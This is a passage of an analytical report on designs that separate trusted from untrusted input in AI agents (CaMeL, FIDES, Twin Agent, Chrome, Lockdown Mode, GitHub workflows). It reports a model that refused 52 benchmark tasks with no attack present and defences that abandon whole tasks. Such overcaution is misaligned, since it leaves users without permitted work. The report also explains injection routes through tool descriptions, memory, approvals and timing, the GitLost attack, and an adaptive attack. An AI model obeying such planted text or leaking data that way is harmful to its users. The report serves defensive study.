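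The team divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2% rate is weak evidence that the boundary is safe to leave open, because the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without any separation.

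Multi-CaMeL also depends on CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss some influences of untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby, Gordon and Sands on this flaw. For example, a program might set a reply to "no" and change it to "yes" if a stranger's email meets some condition. When the condition fails, the program skips the line that would have changed the reply, so "no" may keep its trusted tag even though the email determined it. The guarantee also covers only agents arranged in a tree, and the team leaves to later work the case of agents that share a memory or talk to each other as equals.

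### Tool descriptions, memory and the user's screen

The notification agent failed because its planner read hostile text that had arrived as a request. Tool descriptions can also carry hostile text to a planner, as QuickRide's did in the attacks on IsolateGPT. They can even add steps to a plan. A currency converter's description might include an instruction to submit the user's contact list first, and the planner would write this step into its program.

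*Can CaMeLs Talk?* counts tool descriptions as trusted, so the resulting program can still meet its formal definition of control-flow integrity. CaMeL's planners also need longer descriptions than ordinary agents, which can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it. A CaMeL planner has to write code to process the output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the format of every output to the tool descriptions. Dongol's proofs do not cover poisoned descriptions.

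Stored memory can carry untrusted data from one day to the next, much as messages carry it between agents, as in the attack on the payslips. A separated agent is exposed if it loads saved notes into the planner's prompt. For example, a hotel's email could plant a note that the user prefers to pay deposits by bank transfer, and the planner may arrange a transfer a week later. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn of a similar problem if an agent keeps its conversation history between requests from other agents.

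Some attacks need no tool call. A user asks for a summary of an email about a parcel, and the summary says that delivery failed and gives a link for paying a small fee. The user follows the link and enters a card number. Ordinary code can strip links and images from the summary, but it can't easily detect a persuasive lie. A summary might also prepare the user for an approval request, by saying that a supplier has moved and that the assistant will soon ask to confirm the new address.

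### Approvals, timing and refusals

Approval requests are also weak because the agent may take a different action from the one the user approved. Dongol describes an assistant that repeatedly reads an email, gets its user, Alice, to approve a reply, and sends that reply. The assistant also holds private data that no reply should contain.

If Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one use, the agent leaks private data. The attacker's email contains an instruction to send the data, and the model follows it just after Alice approves her reply and just before the plan sends that reply. The monitor allows the call because the tool is approved. Alice's own reply then fails because the injected call has used up her approval.

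If Alice approves the exact contents of the call, the monitor refuses the injected message unless the private data is identical to her reply, so the attacker receives only replies she approved. Dongol proves this for every injection that tries to use the sending tool, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

An attacker who can measure timing can still learn whether the private data is identical to the reply. Normally, the monitor refuses the injected call and the reply goes out at its planned step. If the two are identical, the monitor allows the injected call, and the same message goes out one step earlier. This leak matters little for a long document, which would hardly ever match a reply, but it matters more for a secret with few possible values, such as a yes or no.

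Refusals can also reveal secrets. Suppose a private setting determines whether an agent may use an internal tool, and an injected instruction makes the agent try it. If the refusal appears in an error message or log that the attacker can read, the attacker learns the setting. The dual-model assistant whose tags block every reply has the same problem, since an error report that includes the blocked draft would also expose the notes it quotes.

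Dongol gives a similar example in which the list of permitted web addresses contains only a newsletter's address, so no permitted request can contain a secret. But an attacker can inject an instruction to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. Anyone who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns the bit. If the agent also sends a completion message, someone who can observe both sees two messages when the bit is 0 and one when it is 1.

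A formal proof may miss this last leak. Dongol's basic observer model compares only runs that send the same number of messages between one read and the next, so it can't detect a difference in the count. The fence theorem's main guarantee uses this model. These examples show what a fully obedient model could leak, and nobody has measured how often real models would leak this way. Repetition would make the leaks more serious. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism that CaMeL can reveal a little more each time it retries a failed program, though their own version doesn't retry.

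### Which channels a rule can close

| Channel | What closes or narrows it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Altered content in a permitted argument | Fixed fields in place of free text, and a separate model copy for each source | False content that fits the field |
| False answer from the quarantined model | Tags that keep private data from leaving, and a short list of possible answers | A wrong answer from the list |
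| Choice between planned branches | Tags that cover conditions, and narrower searches | Outside facts that the task needs for its decision |
| Requests between agents | Separate channels for instructions and data | False data and branch steering |
| Tool descriptions | Vetted descriptions, or planning without them | A malicious tool that suits the task |
| Stored memory | Tags that stay on saved notes | False notes used as data |
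| Text shown to the user | Removal of links and images | Persuasive falsehoods |
| Timing, refusals and message counts | Exact approvals, hidden refusals, and plans whose course doesn't depend on secrets | Whatever else an outsider can observe |

Stricter policies work best where developers have mistaken untrusted text for trusted text. They can keep untrusted text from reaching the planner through other agents, tool descriptions and memory by checking only its origin. They can also stop many leaks through branches and refusals, although a policy that treats everything influenced by private data as private may block legitimate replies too.

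Narrower formats work best against text that a later model or the user would read. A number can't contain an instruction, and a summary without links can't take the user to a website. A developer can require both restrictions and check them with ordinary code.

Neither method can verify that outside information is true. If the user's task depends on information that only a stranger can supply, the stranger can supply false information in the right format.

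### A false price

Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing agent to buy 20 boxes of paper from whichever of three approved suppliers is cheapest, for at most €600. The agent uses all the protections described so far. Its program is complete before any model opens a website. A quarantined model reads each supplier's page and may return only a price. Ordinary code then picks the lowest price and places the order.

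Two of three suppliers charge €24 and €25 a box. The third charges €29, but its page contains hidden text giving the price as €19. The quarantined model returns 19, so the program orders from that supplier. The bill for 20 boxes is €580, which is within the limit but €100 more than the cheapest supplier would have charged.

The order would pass a policy check. The supplier is on the approved list, the price has the right type, and its tag correctly names the supplier's page as the source. The agent took only planned actions and disclosed no secret. A policy that required a trusted price would block every order, since all the prices come from suppliers. A narrower format wouldn't help much either, because if the program rejected any price below €20, the supplier would claim €21.

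The program could catch this falsehood by comparing the quoted price with the checkout total before paying. At €19 a box, the total should be €380, so the program would stop the purchase if the bill were €580. This works because the checkout total, unlike the text on the page, binds the supplier. But the supplier could charge €19 and deliver thinner paper or smaller boxes. That requires no hidden text and might deceive a human buyer too.

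Hidden text gives the supplier an extra advantage, because a person looking at the page would have seen €29. The developers can reduce that advantage by checking the price against a second source, and can limit the damage with a spending cap or by buying only from suppliers that accept returns. These are ordinary precautions for buyers, and a security rule could require them. But a rule that no untrusted content may influence a purchase would forbid the agent altogether, because comparing prices means letting suppliers' claims affect the choice.

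## What separation costs in completed tasks

Even when a separation design doesn't rule out an agent's whole job, it can make the agent fail at some tasks it would otherwise complete. Researchers estimate this loss by measuring utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with and without separation.

### Measuring utility with AgentDojo

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark that FIDES and multi-CaMeL were tested on. It has four suites of simulated tasks, which Peters-Gill and colleagues break down as follows:

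| Suite | User tasks | Attack goals | What the agent's tools handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | Email, calendar and files |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | Messages, channels and web pages |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Hotels, restaurants, rental cars and flights |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | Payments and account details |

Pairing each user task with each attack goal in its suite gives 949 cases. In each case, an attacker has placed an instruction in something a tool returns. The simulation keeps track of every message, payment and booking. As *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains, it then checks separately whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines three measures:

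- **Benign utility** is the fraction of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the fraction of cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the fraction of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. An agent that makes both payments fails on security and on utility under attack, while one that makes neither stops the attack but leaves the user's bill unpaid.

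An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. Some published defences come close to this. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Data Sentinel on GPT-4o with attacks placed in the user's own request. Fewer than 4% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer than 4% of the attacked tasks, because Data Sentinel ends the whole task when it detects an injection. On AgentDojo, a separate classifier reduced benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, from 85% to 40%.

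Stopping more attacks doesn't always mean completing fewer tasks. *CT0* (2026) reports that, in tests on 32 AgentDojo tasks, one guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed benign tasks from 23 to 13. Another guard model did better on both counts, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed benign tasks. A filter that matched fixed text patterns stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

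An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading if the agent was merely hesitant. *Render Before Reading* describes trials in which no attack succeeded, but the agent had often put off a payment because the instruction left out details, so a more complete instruction might have worked.

### Measured costs

CaMeL's effect on task completion is easiest to judge from later papers by other teams that ran it. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own design. Foerster and colleagues adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to computer-use agents and tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The models and tasks differ between tests, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a row, or between rows with the same model and benchmark.

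| Design | Model and benchmark | Undefended | Defended | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, run by Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 30.9% | – |
| Twin Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 62.9% | – |
| Twin Agent | GPT-5.2, software bugs with injected reports | 61.2% | 62.5% | About 2× the money |
| CaMeL, adapted by Foerster and colleagues | UI-TARS, 60 OSWorld tasks that it solves undefended | 100% | 41.7% on the first attempt, 65.0% within five | 1.88× the tokens |
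| FIDES, adapted by Foerster and colleagues | The same | 100% | 33.3% on the first attempt, 66.7% within five | 29.6× the tokens |
| AgentVisor, from Ying and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 85.0% | 85.0% | 1.41× the time |

In Hu and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. To save computing, they let its planner retry a failed program 3 times instead of 10. They say this lowered the result from roughly 35% in the original CaMeL paper, so the retry limit explains only a small part of the loss.

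Foerster and colleagues report that their CaMeL agent retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved 28.4% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 56.9% within five. These appear to be the tasks that the model solved undefended, since adding the 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as successes by default gives exactly its undefended score of 37.7%. The five-attempt figure is relevant in practice only if something can recognise the successful attempt, and it leaves out whatever the failed attempts did to the user's computer.

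The reported 19% improvement from separation for UI-TARS, a small model, also compares unequal numbers of attempts. The separated agent solved 29.0% of tasks within three attempts, while the undefended agent solved 24.4% in one. On the first attempt alone, the separated agent would score 22.0%, so separation slightly reduced task completion.

FIDES used far more tokens than CaMeL because it sends its planner the full history at every step. The consensus check, in which a second model reviews what the first saw on the screen, raised CaMeL's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

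AgentVisor caused no measured loss of benign utility, but its separation is weaker because it relies on a model's judgement. A second model, which doesn't read the raw untrusted content, judges whether each proposed tool call fits the user's request. The average task took 9.1 seconds instead of 6.5, and 11.3 seconds under attack, because the agent had to revise rejected calls. The agent completed 67% of attacked tasks when it could retry once, but only 13% when the reviewer could only block calls.

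Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the widest comparison across models. They ran CaMeL in every agent of a multi-agent system, testing it on AgentDojo's tasks and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. They removed 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that no agent could complete as written.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, undefended | With CaMeL | AgentDojo's tasks, undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
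| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's AgentDojo scores cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the other 52 even with no attack present, perhaps because it classified the benchmark as a security test. With Multi-CaMeL, which also secures the boundary between agents, the average drop on AssetOpsBench was only slightly larger, at 3.2 percentage points. On AgentDojo's tasks, Multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's score further, to 66.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 26.8%.

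None of these agents had data-flow policies, so the losses come from planning in advance and from the limits on communication. A product that also checked recipients and readers before each call might complete even fewer tasks.

### When the next step is in the content

Some of these failures are unavoidable for an agent that has to plan before it reads. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to do what her manager requested in a recent email, which was to book a room, move a meeting and send some slides to a client. No planner, however capable, can plan these tasks without reading the email.

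A coding agent has the same problem with a bug report. In SWE-bench, an agent is given a real report from GitHub and has to repair the code. Hu and colleagues added hostile instructions to the reports, such as to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one. The undefended agent followed them in 97% of cases. They then split the agent in two, so that the half that could change the code couldn't read the report or communicate with the half that could. No attacks succeeded, but the agent didn't repair a single bug, because the half that could change the code had no information about what was wrong. Most dual-model designs allow some communication, so this is an extreme case.

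More often, the agent learns partway through a task that it needs an extra step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of CaMeL's failures, because its program can't add a step once it is running. In some of the AssetOpsBench failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program continued anyway, because the planner had written it before the data came back.

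*Kaer* (2026) describes a system that can revise its plan with security in mind. The system solved 8 of 14 tasks full of unexpected obstacles. Most of the other six required information the agent could only get during the task, such as where some data was stored. Magentic-One, whose planner reads every reply from the other agents and is therefore open to injection, completed most of these tasks. ControlValve, which applies fixed rules about which agents and instructions it may use, completed the fewest tasks with the two GPT-5.6 models in the test. It completed more when the researchers removed the rules.

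### Recovering some of the lost tasks

Developers can recover some of these tasks by splitting them into two sessions. For the manager's email, it could work like this:

1. A session with no privileged tools reads the email and lists what it asks for.
2. Alice looks at the list and selects the actions she wants.
3. A new session plans from her selection without reading the email.

The instructions now come from Alice. But the software mustn't simply paste the list into the new session, or text from the email would reach the planner as a trusted request, as it did in the attack on the notification agent. Alice also has to notice any hostile items on the list.

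Confirmation takes less work when only one or two steps depend on the email. The assistant could prepare the message to the client and show Alice the exact recipient and attachment before sending it. Confirmation suits a rare, important action better than a task with twenty small steps.

A narrow output format can work without Alice's help if the developers know what emails usually ask for. The quarantined model could choose an action from a list, such as booking a room, moving a meeting or sending a file, and fill in a date or a name. The planner would have a branch for each action. The assistant could handle routine requests but not unusual ones, and the manager's email could still supply a wrong date.

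Bug reports are harder to fit into a fixed format. A file name, a line number and the type of error may be enough to find a simple crash, but instructions for reproducing a bug are often commands that the agent has to run. Developers could let an agent run them in a sandbox with no passwords or network access, and have a person review the fix before it goes into the main code. Hostile text in the report could still affect the fix, so the code's security would depend on that review.

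The maintenance tasks with substituted data may be the easiest to recover. Ordinary code can compare the machine and dates in the answer with those in the request and stop the program if they don't match. This wouldn't find the missing data, but it would at least keep the user from getting a wrong answer.

### Twin Agent

Hu and colleagues argue that fixed formats often fail because a document mixes useful and irrelevant information in ways that developers can't predict. Their design, Twin Agent, lets free text through but keeps it very short. It has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent can read untrusted content but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent can take those actions but can't read the content. To repair a bug, they repeat these steps:

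1. The Explore Agent reads the bug report, the code and everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
2. It writes a hint of at most 100 characters with the information that the Safe Agent needs for its next step.
3. The software cuts or blocks a hint that is too long, and a language model checks the hint for signs of an injection.
4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, chooses a command and runs it.
5. Both agents see the result.

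The idea comes from residual coding, a compression method that transmits only what the receiver can't already predict. Because the Explore Agent can see the Safe Agent's progress, it doesn't have to summarise the whole report. Ideally, it would choose the hint H that solves

min D(π_s(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)), with length(H) ≤ b.

T is the trusted information, U is the untrusted content and I is the Safe Agent's history. π is the action that an undefended agent would choose, π_s is the action that the Safe Agent chooses, and D measures the difference between the two actions. The best hint is the one of at most b characters that brings the Safe Agent's behaviour closest to the undefended agent's. The software prompts the Explore Agent for a useful hint instead of calculating this minimum.

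The design assumes that an attacker needs many words to deceive a strong model. Hu and colleagues base this on their observation that injections still work on the latest models, but mostly long ones that gradually persuade them. A task, however, may need only a few words at each step.

In the first results, Twin Agent repaired 62.5% of bugs when given the injected bug reports, and no attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, with 200 characters per hint, it completed 61 of 97 tasks, one more than the undefended agent. It completed only 14 of the 21 Slack tasks, compared with 19 for the undefended agent, but did slightly better than that agent in the other suites.

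The team also tried an adaptive attack on the bug-repair agent. An automated attacker refined each hostile hint over 100 rounds, and the bug report told the Explore Agent to copy that hint exactly, which it did every time. At least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of all tasks). When the team repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so the failures seem to be partly random, though someone who can file many bug reports gets many attempts.

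A short hint can still contain a harmful instruction. "Delete the file tests/login.py, it causes the crash" fits in 100 characters. The length limit leaves the attacker little room to make such a claim convincing, but the Safe Agent and the detector still have to judge it. Longer hints improved utility but also made attacks more successful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee. The bug-repair version also lets the Safe Agent read the code directly, so it protects against hostile reports but not hostile text in the code.

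### Separating proposal from approval

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a different division, based on the accounting principle that nobody should approve their own request. A planner proposes actions, a policy gate decides on them, an executor runs the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once.

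Jing assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The main attacks were 117 commands disguised to get past the rules, for example with an unusually written file path. The legitimate tasks were 54 ordinary operations on files and workflows.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
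| The full design | 30.8% | 0% |
| The full design and the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox produced the last large gain in security and all of the measured loss in utility. It originally appeared to deny 11 of 54 tasks (20.4%), but Jing found that five of those denials came from a mistake in how the benchmark simulated the sandbox. The other six occurred because the gate allowed work in the computer's temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder. Better configuration might therefore recover some of these tasks. The six remaining denials are 11% of the tasks, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

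When Jing ran some of the attacks in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, a rate similar to that in simulation. One deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox didn't prevent deletions on a different disk volume.

For comparison, Jing had three models judge a smaller sample of cases, with instructions to seek approval before anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks and held up 1 of 30 legitimate tasks. GPT-6 Astra let through all 59 attacks and held up none of the legitimate tasks. The samples differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with the table, but the difference in security is very large. The gate uses no tokens, while the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

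One independent researcher did this work and has submitted it to a journal. It also starts after the agent has proposed an action, so it doesn't test whether untrusted content led to that action. Such a gate can limit the damage from an injection, but if the rules permit both, it can't distinguish an action the user wanted from one a stranger suggested.

### Costs that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks mostly count finished tasks and leave out the work people do to make the defence usable. Jing's main results treat every request for approval as granted, so a task that needs the user's permission counts as completed. Some models would interrupt the user constantly with these requests. In the separate test of the three models, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its decisions on legitimate tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 62.7%.

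Someone also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones, and the results would have depended on the choice. The tests therefore don't show how often a strict policy would block legitimate calls.

Labels need similar work. AgentDojo provides none, so Costa and colleagues added their own to test FIDES, inferring from the task descriptions who should be allowed to read each piece of data. They didn't separately label data nested inside other data because none of the tasks required it. A company would have to review its labels whenever a tool returned a new field or an employee changed teams. Jing's mismatched folder lists show how easily two sets of permissions can diverge, even in a small system.

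The engineering can also take a lot of work. Foerster and colleagues first gave their planner only general instructions, and the agent solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. After they taught the planner to look at the screen, check its assumptions and plan for common problems, the agent solved 35. They say this took about as much effort as building a complete computer-use agent. Jing's tests uncovered four faults in the implementation that no design review had found. One let an attacker replace a file after it was approved but before it ran.

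A system can also slow down as its log grows, which a short benchmark would not show. In Jing's system, checking an approval took 4 to 6 milliseconds when the log was empty. With 50,000 entries, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds. A repair reduced that to 228 milliseconds.

### Better planning models

A more capable planner can anticipate more possible events and write branches for them. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the planner mattered far more than the model that read the screen. Three very different screen-reading models solved between 65.0% and 68.3% of the same tasks within five attempts. When the team compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and Grok-4 came second with 10. The weaker planners often left out branches for unexpected screens.

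Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the loss in completed tasks tends to shrink as models improve. On AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered task completion by about 40 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 13 for GPT-5.5. The AssetOpsBench results are less clear. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average, compared with 21.6 for all five models, but GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points while Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than the older GPT-4.1. The trend is plausible but not firmly established, because the results cover only five models from three companies and have fairly wide margins of error.

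Better models will probably help most with steps that a planner could have foreseen, such as a missing file or an unusual cookie banner. They may do little for tasks that depend on facts the planner can't know in advance. In the *Kaer* tests, switching from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-5.6 Sol improved the competing systems, mostly on tasks that Kaer could already solve. Kaer solved the same 8 of 14 tasks with both models, and the other 6 mostly depended on such facts.

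## Whether the designs are ready for general use

Better models may make separation less burdensome, but a rule written today would have to rely on designs that companies can already build. Since late 2025, several companies have released products that use some of these ideas, so the evidence no longer comes only from research prototypes.

### What a requirement would need

An authority that makes a design compulsory has to know that developers can build it and that assessors can recognise it. Parameterised queries meet that standard. Developers agree on what they are, the major databases support them, and a reviewer can search a program for queries that paste in a visitor's text instead. The equivalent evidence for a separation design would be:

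1. a stable definition, so that two assessors reach the same verdict on the same product;
2. a conformance check, meaning a test or inspection that a product can pass or fail;
3. independent implementations, which show that other teams can follow the description and that buyers won't depend on one company;
4. production use by people who did not build the system;
5. testing by outside attackers who know how the system works and have a reason to break it;
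6. known costs in completed tasks, money and staff time.

A voluntary guide can do without some of these, but a law that penalises developers needs at least the definition and the check, because developers have to know in advance what counts as compliance.

### Chrome's action checker

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that a planning model reads the pages and proposes each action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects it. The critic sees metadata about the action but not the unfiltered page, so text on a website can't reach it directly.

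Parker says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's design, but Chrome nearly reverses their arrangement. Its planner constantly reads untrusted text, and a critic model that hasn't read that text checks the result, much as in AgentVisor. If a user asks for a blue T-shirt and a fake review steers the planner to a worse seller's version, adding that shirt to the cart still fits the user's goal, so the critic is likely to allow it.

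Chrome also limits which origins (roughly, websites) the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of origins the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. An agent collecting recipe ingredients would then have no access to the user's logged-in bank account. A variant of the critic decides whether a new origin is relevant, so this limit also depends partly on a model. Some other checks use ordinary code, which lets the planner visit an address that the planner wrote only if the address is already known and public, and asks the user to confirm visits to sites on a list of sensitive ones.

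The first release tracked only the list of origins where the agent may act. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the critic, the origin limits and human approval as the basis of Chrome's protection for businesses, but doesn't mention a separate list of origins the agent may read. Google tests the agent against automatically generated malicious sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching its security boundaries. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate.

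### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode enforces a stricter limit with ordinary code. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so it can't send data to an attacker by requesting a page, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode.

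This design applies the combination rule by removing external communication. Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Help* that it "looks really good to me" and connected it to the lethal trifecta. The design shows that a company can offer consumers a strict limit that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes gaps in the limit. Personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent every data leak.

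OpenAI also calls the setting "not necessary for most users". The setting gets much of its security by switching the agent off, so it provides little evidence that a useful agent can work under the same restrictions.

### FIDES in Microsoft's tools

McKerchar, writing for Sophos, says that no mainstream agent harness (the program that runs an agent's loop and tools) has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. McKerchar names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and adds that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL exists.

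Microsoft has since made part of this claim less accurate, or was already doing so when he wrote. On 20 May 2026, it announced that Agent Framework, its software library for building agents, included FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report tells it to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The attack proceeds as follows:

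1. The framework labels the report as untrusted when the agent fetches it.
2. In the configuration used for the example, the model reads the report, follows the instruction and opens the secret file.
3. The framework labels the file's contents as private, and the agent's whole context becomes private too.
4. The agent tries to post the comment. The posting tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

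By default, the framework also stores the report in a variable hidden from the planner, as the research version of FIDES does. Developers can therefore install a dual-model design with capability labels today.

Microsoft's framework is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. Its quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up. Microsoft warns in its announcement that the framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, but lists the default as untrusted and public in its documentation. An assessor would need to know which default applies, because a forgotten label could leave an agent unprotected if the output is treated as trusted, or block legitimate work if it is treated as untrusted.

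A later post, Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Users must turn it on with a feature flag, and it covers only selected tools in GitHub's own connector. That connector can label everything from a private repository as trusted and everything from a public one as untrusted. These labels are easy to apply, but a private repository may contain text that an employee copied from a stranger, and that text would be labeled trusted too.

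McKerchar's claim therefore still holds for what ordinary users get by default, but no longer for what developers can find in a major company's framework. Microsoft's releases don't apply to Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes or Gemini CLI, and the feature is optional and experimental, not a production-grade CaMeL.

### GitHub's conformance check

GitHub has documented what separation requires more fully than the other companies have. Its Agentic Workflows run agents inside GitHub Actions, a service for running automated jobs on code. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read a repository but can't change it, and never holds passwords or access tokens. It can only request changes, such as a new issue or comment. After the agent finishes, ordinary code discards the types of request that the workflow's author didn't allow, limits the number of requests, and removes secrets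 and unwanted links. A separate job then makes the remaining changes.

The agent still chooses which changes to request after reading untrusted text, so this isn't a dual-model design. It is closer to the combination rule, with a tight restriction on changing state. Its main advantage for a regulator is that parts of it are easy to check. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) gives the central requirement as a formula, which in shortened form is

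permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅.

The agent must have no write permissions, which a script checks automatically by reading the workflow files. Other requirements, such as auditing every route by which the agent might obtain the second job's credentials, need human judgement. The specification also defines full and partial conformance. A partial implementation may leave out some kinds of change but must meet every security requirement.

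GitHub's specification is still a working draft, at version 1.29.8 on 1 October 2026, and GitHub warns that later versions may be incompatible. Full conformance requires one method of communication between the agent and the gateway, but the suggested tests check the message format of a different one. GitHub wrote the specification for its own system, so another company would have to adapt it before using it.

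An agent can meet the central requirement and still leak data. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered a workflow that could read both public and private repositories and post public comments. The agent didn't need write permission itself, because the workflow allowed comments as an output. The script would not have flagged the agent's permissions, although the workflow as a whole had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

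GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a GitHub filter that also limits what the agent reads. It selects issues and comments based on each author's relationship to the repository and how people have vetted the content. The filter could keep an attack like GitLost from reaching the agent, but the agent would also miss some reports from strangers. A conformance check of the whole workflow would have to examine the agent's inputs, the repositories it can read and where its output appears.

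### Gaps in CaMeL for company use

In 2025, Tallam and Miller identified several obstacles to deploying CaMeL besides the list of policies that a company would have to maintain, and they proposed a remedy for each. Later work has partly addressed some of these obstacles.

| Gap in CaMeL | Proposed remedy | Later work | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trusts the user's first message | Screen the message for suspicious links and phrases | FIDES trusts the user's messages too | The whole gap |
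| It doesn't inspect the final answer | Check answers before the user sees them | GitHub removes secrets and unwanted links from agents' output | Persuasive falsehoods |
| It needs clearer labels for uploaded files | Label values from uploads and keep them out of irreversible actions | Agent Framework can label each piece of content | Developers have to add the labels |
| Loops, errors and timing can reveal secrets | Limit loops, standardise errors and fix running times | Dongol analysed some leaks through timing and refusals | Protection in products |
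| A second model adds delay | Reuse plans and replace some model calls with ordinary code | Agent Framework can use a cheaper quarantined model | The extra call |
| Each tool needs a policy written in Python | Use a rule language such as Rego, with shared rules | Microsoft built a gateway that uses Rego and includes ready-made policies | Work on each new tool |
| Restricted Python is hard to analyse | Design a small language for plans | CaMeLoT turns each program into a map that software can check | A purpose-built language |

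A program can leak a secret number through a loop that requests a web page once for each unit of the number. Anyone who can read the website's access log can then count the requests and learn the number. Each request may be harmless on its own, so a policy that checks only each request's contents won't detect the leak.

Some of the fixes that Tallam and Miller propose are less convincing than their account of the problems. They cite studies in which static filters blocked fewer than 30% of new jailbreaks, but their own screen for the user's message works partly by matching known phrases. To save time, they suggest combining many documents in one prompt for the quarantined model. A hostile receipt could then change the amounts that the model extracts from all the others, a risk that the map-reduce pattern prevents. They report that reusing plans and replacing model calls cut delay and token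 use by up to half in internal tests, but they don't describe the tests.

Their proposal to vary the checks with the risk has held up better. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need every check and strong approval. Microsoft suggests something similar, based on the descriptions tools already provide. An agent could always use a tool that only reads from a closed system, while a destructive tool would require a person's review. People would then have fewer policies to write, as long as each tool's description is accurate.

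The remaining tools still require considerable work. Adding a new set of tools to Microsoft's gateway requires a description of each tool's output, a function that assigns labels, and either a new policy or a ready-made one.

### Old attacks on a new design

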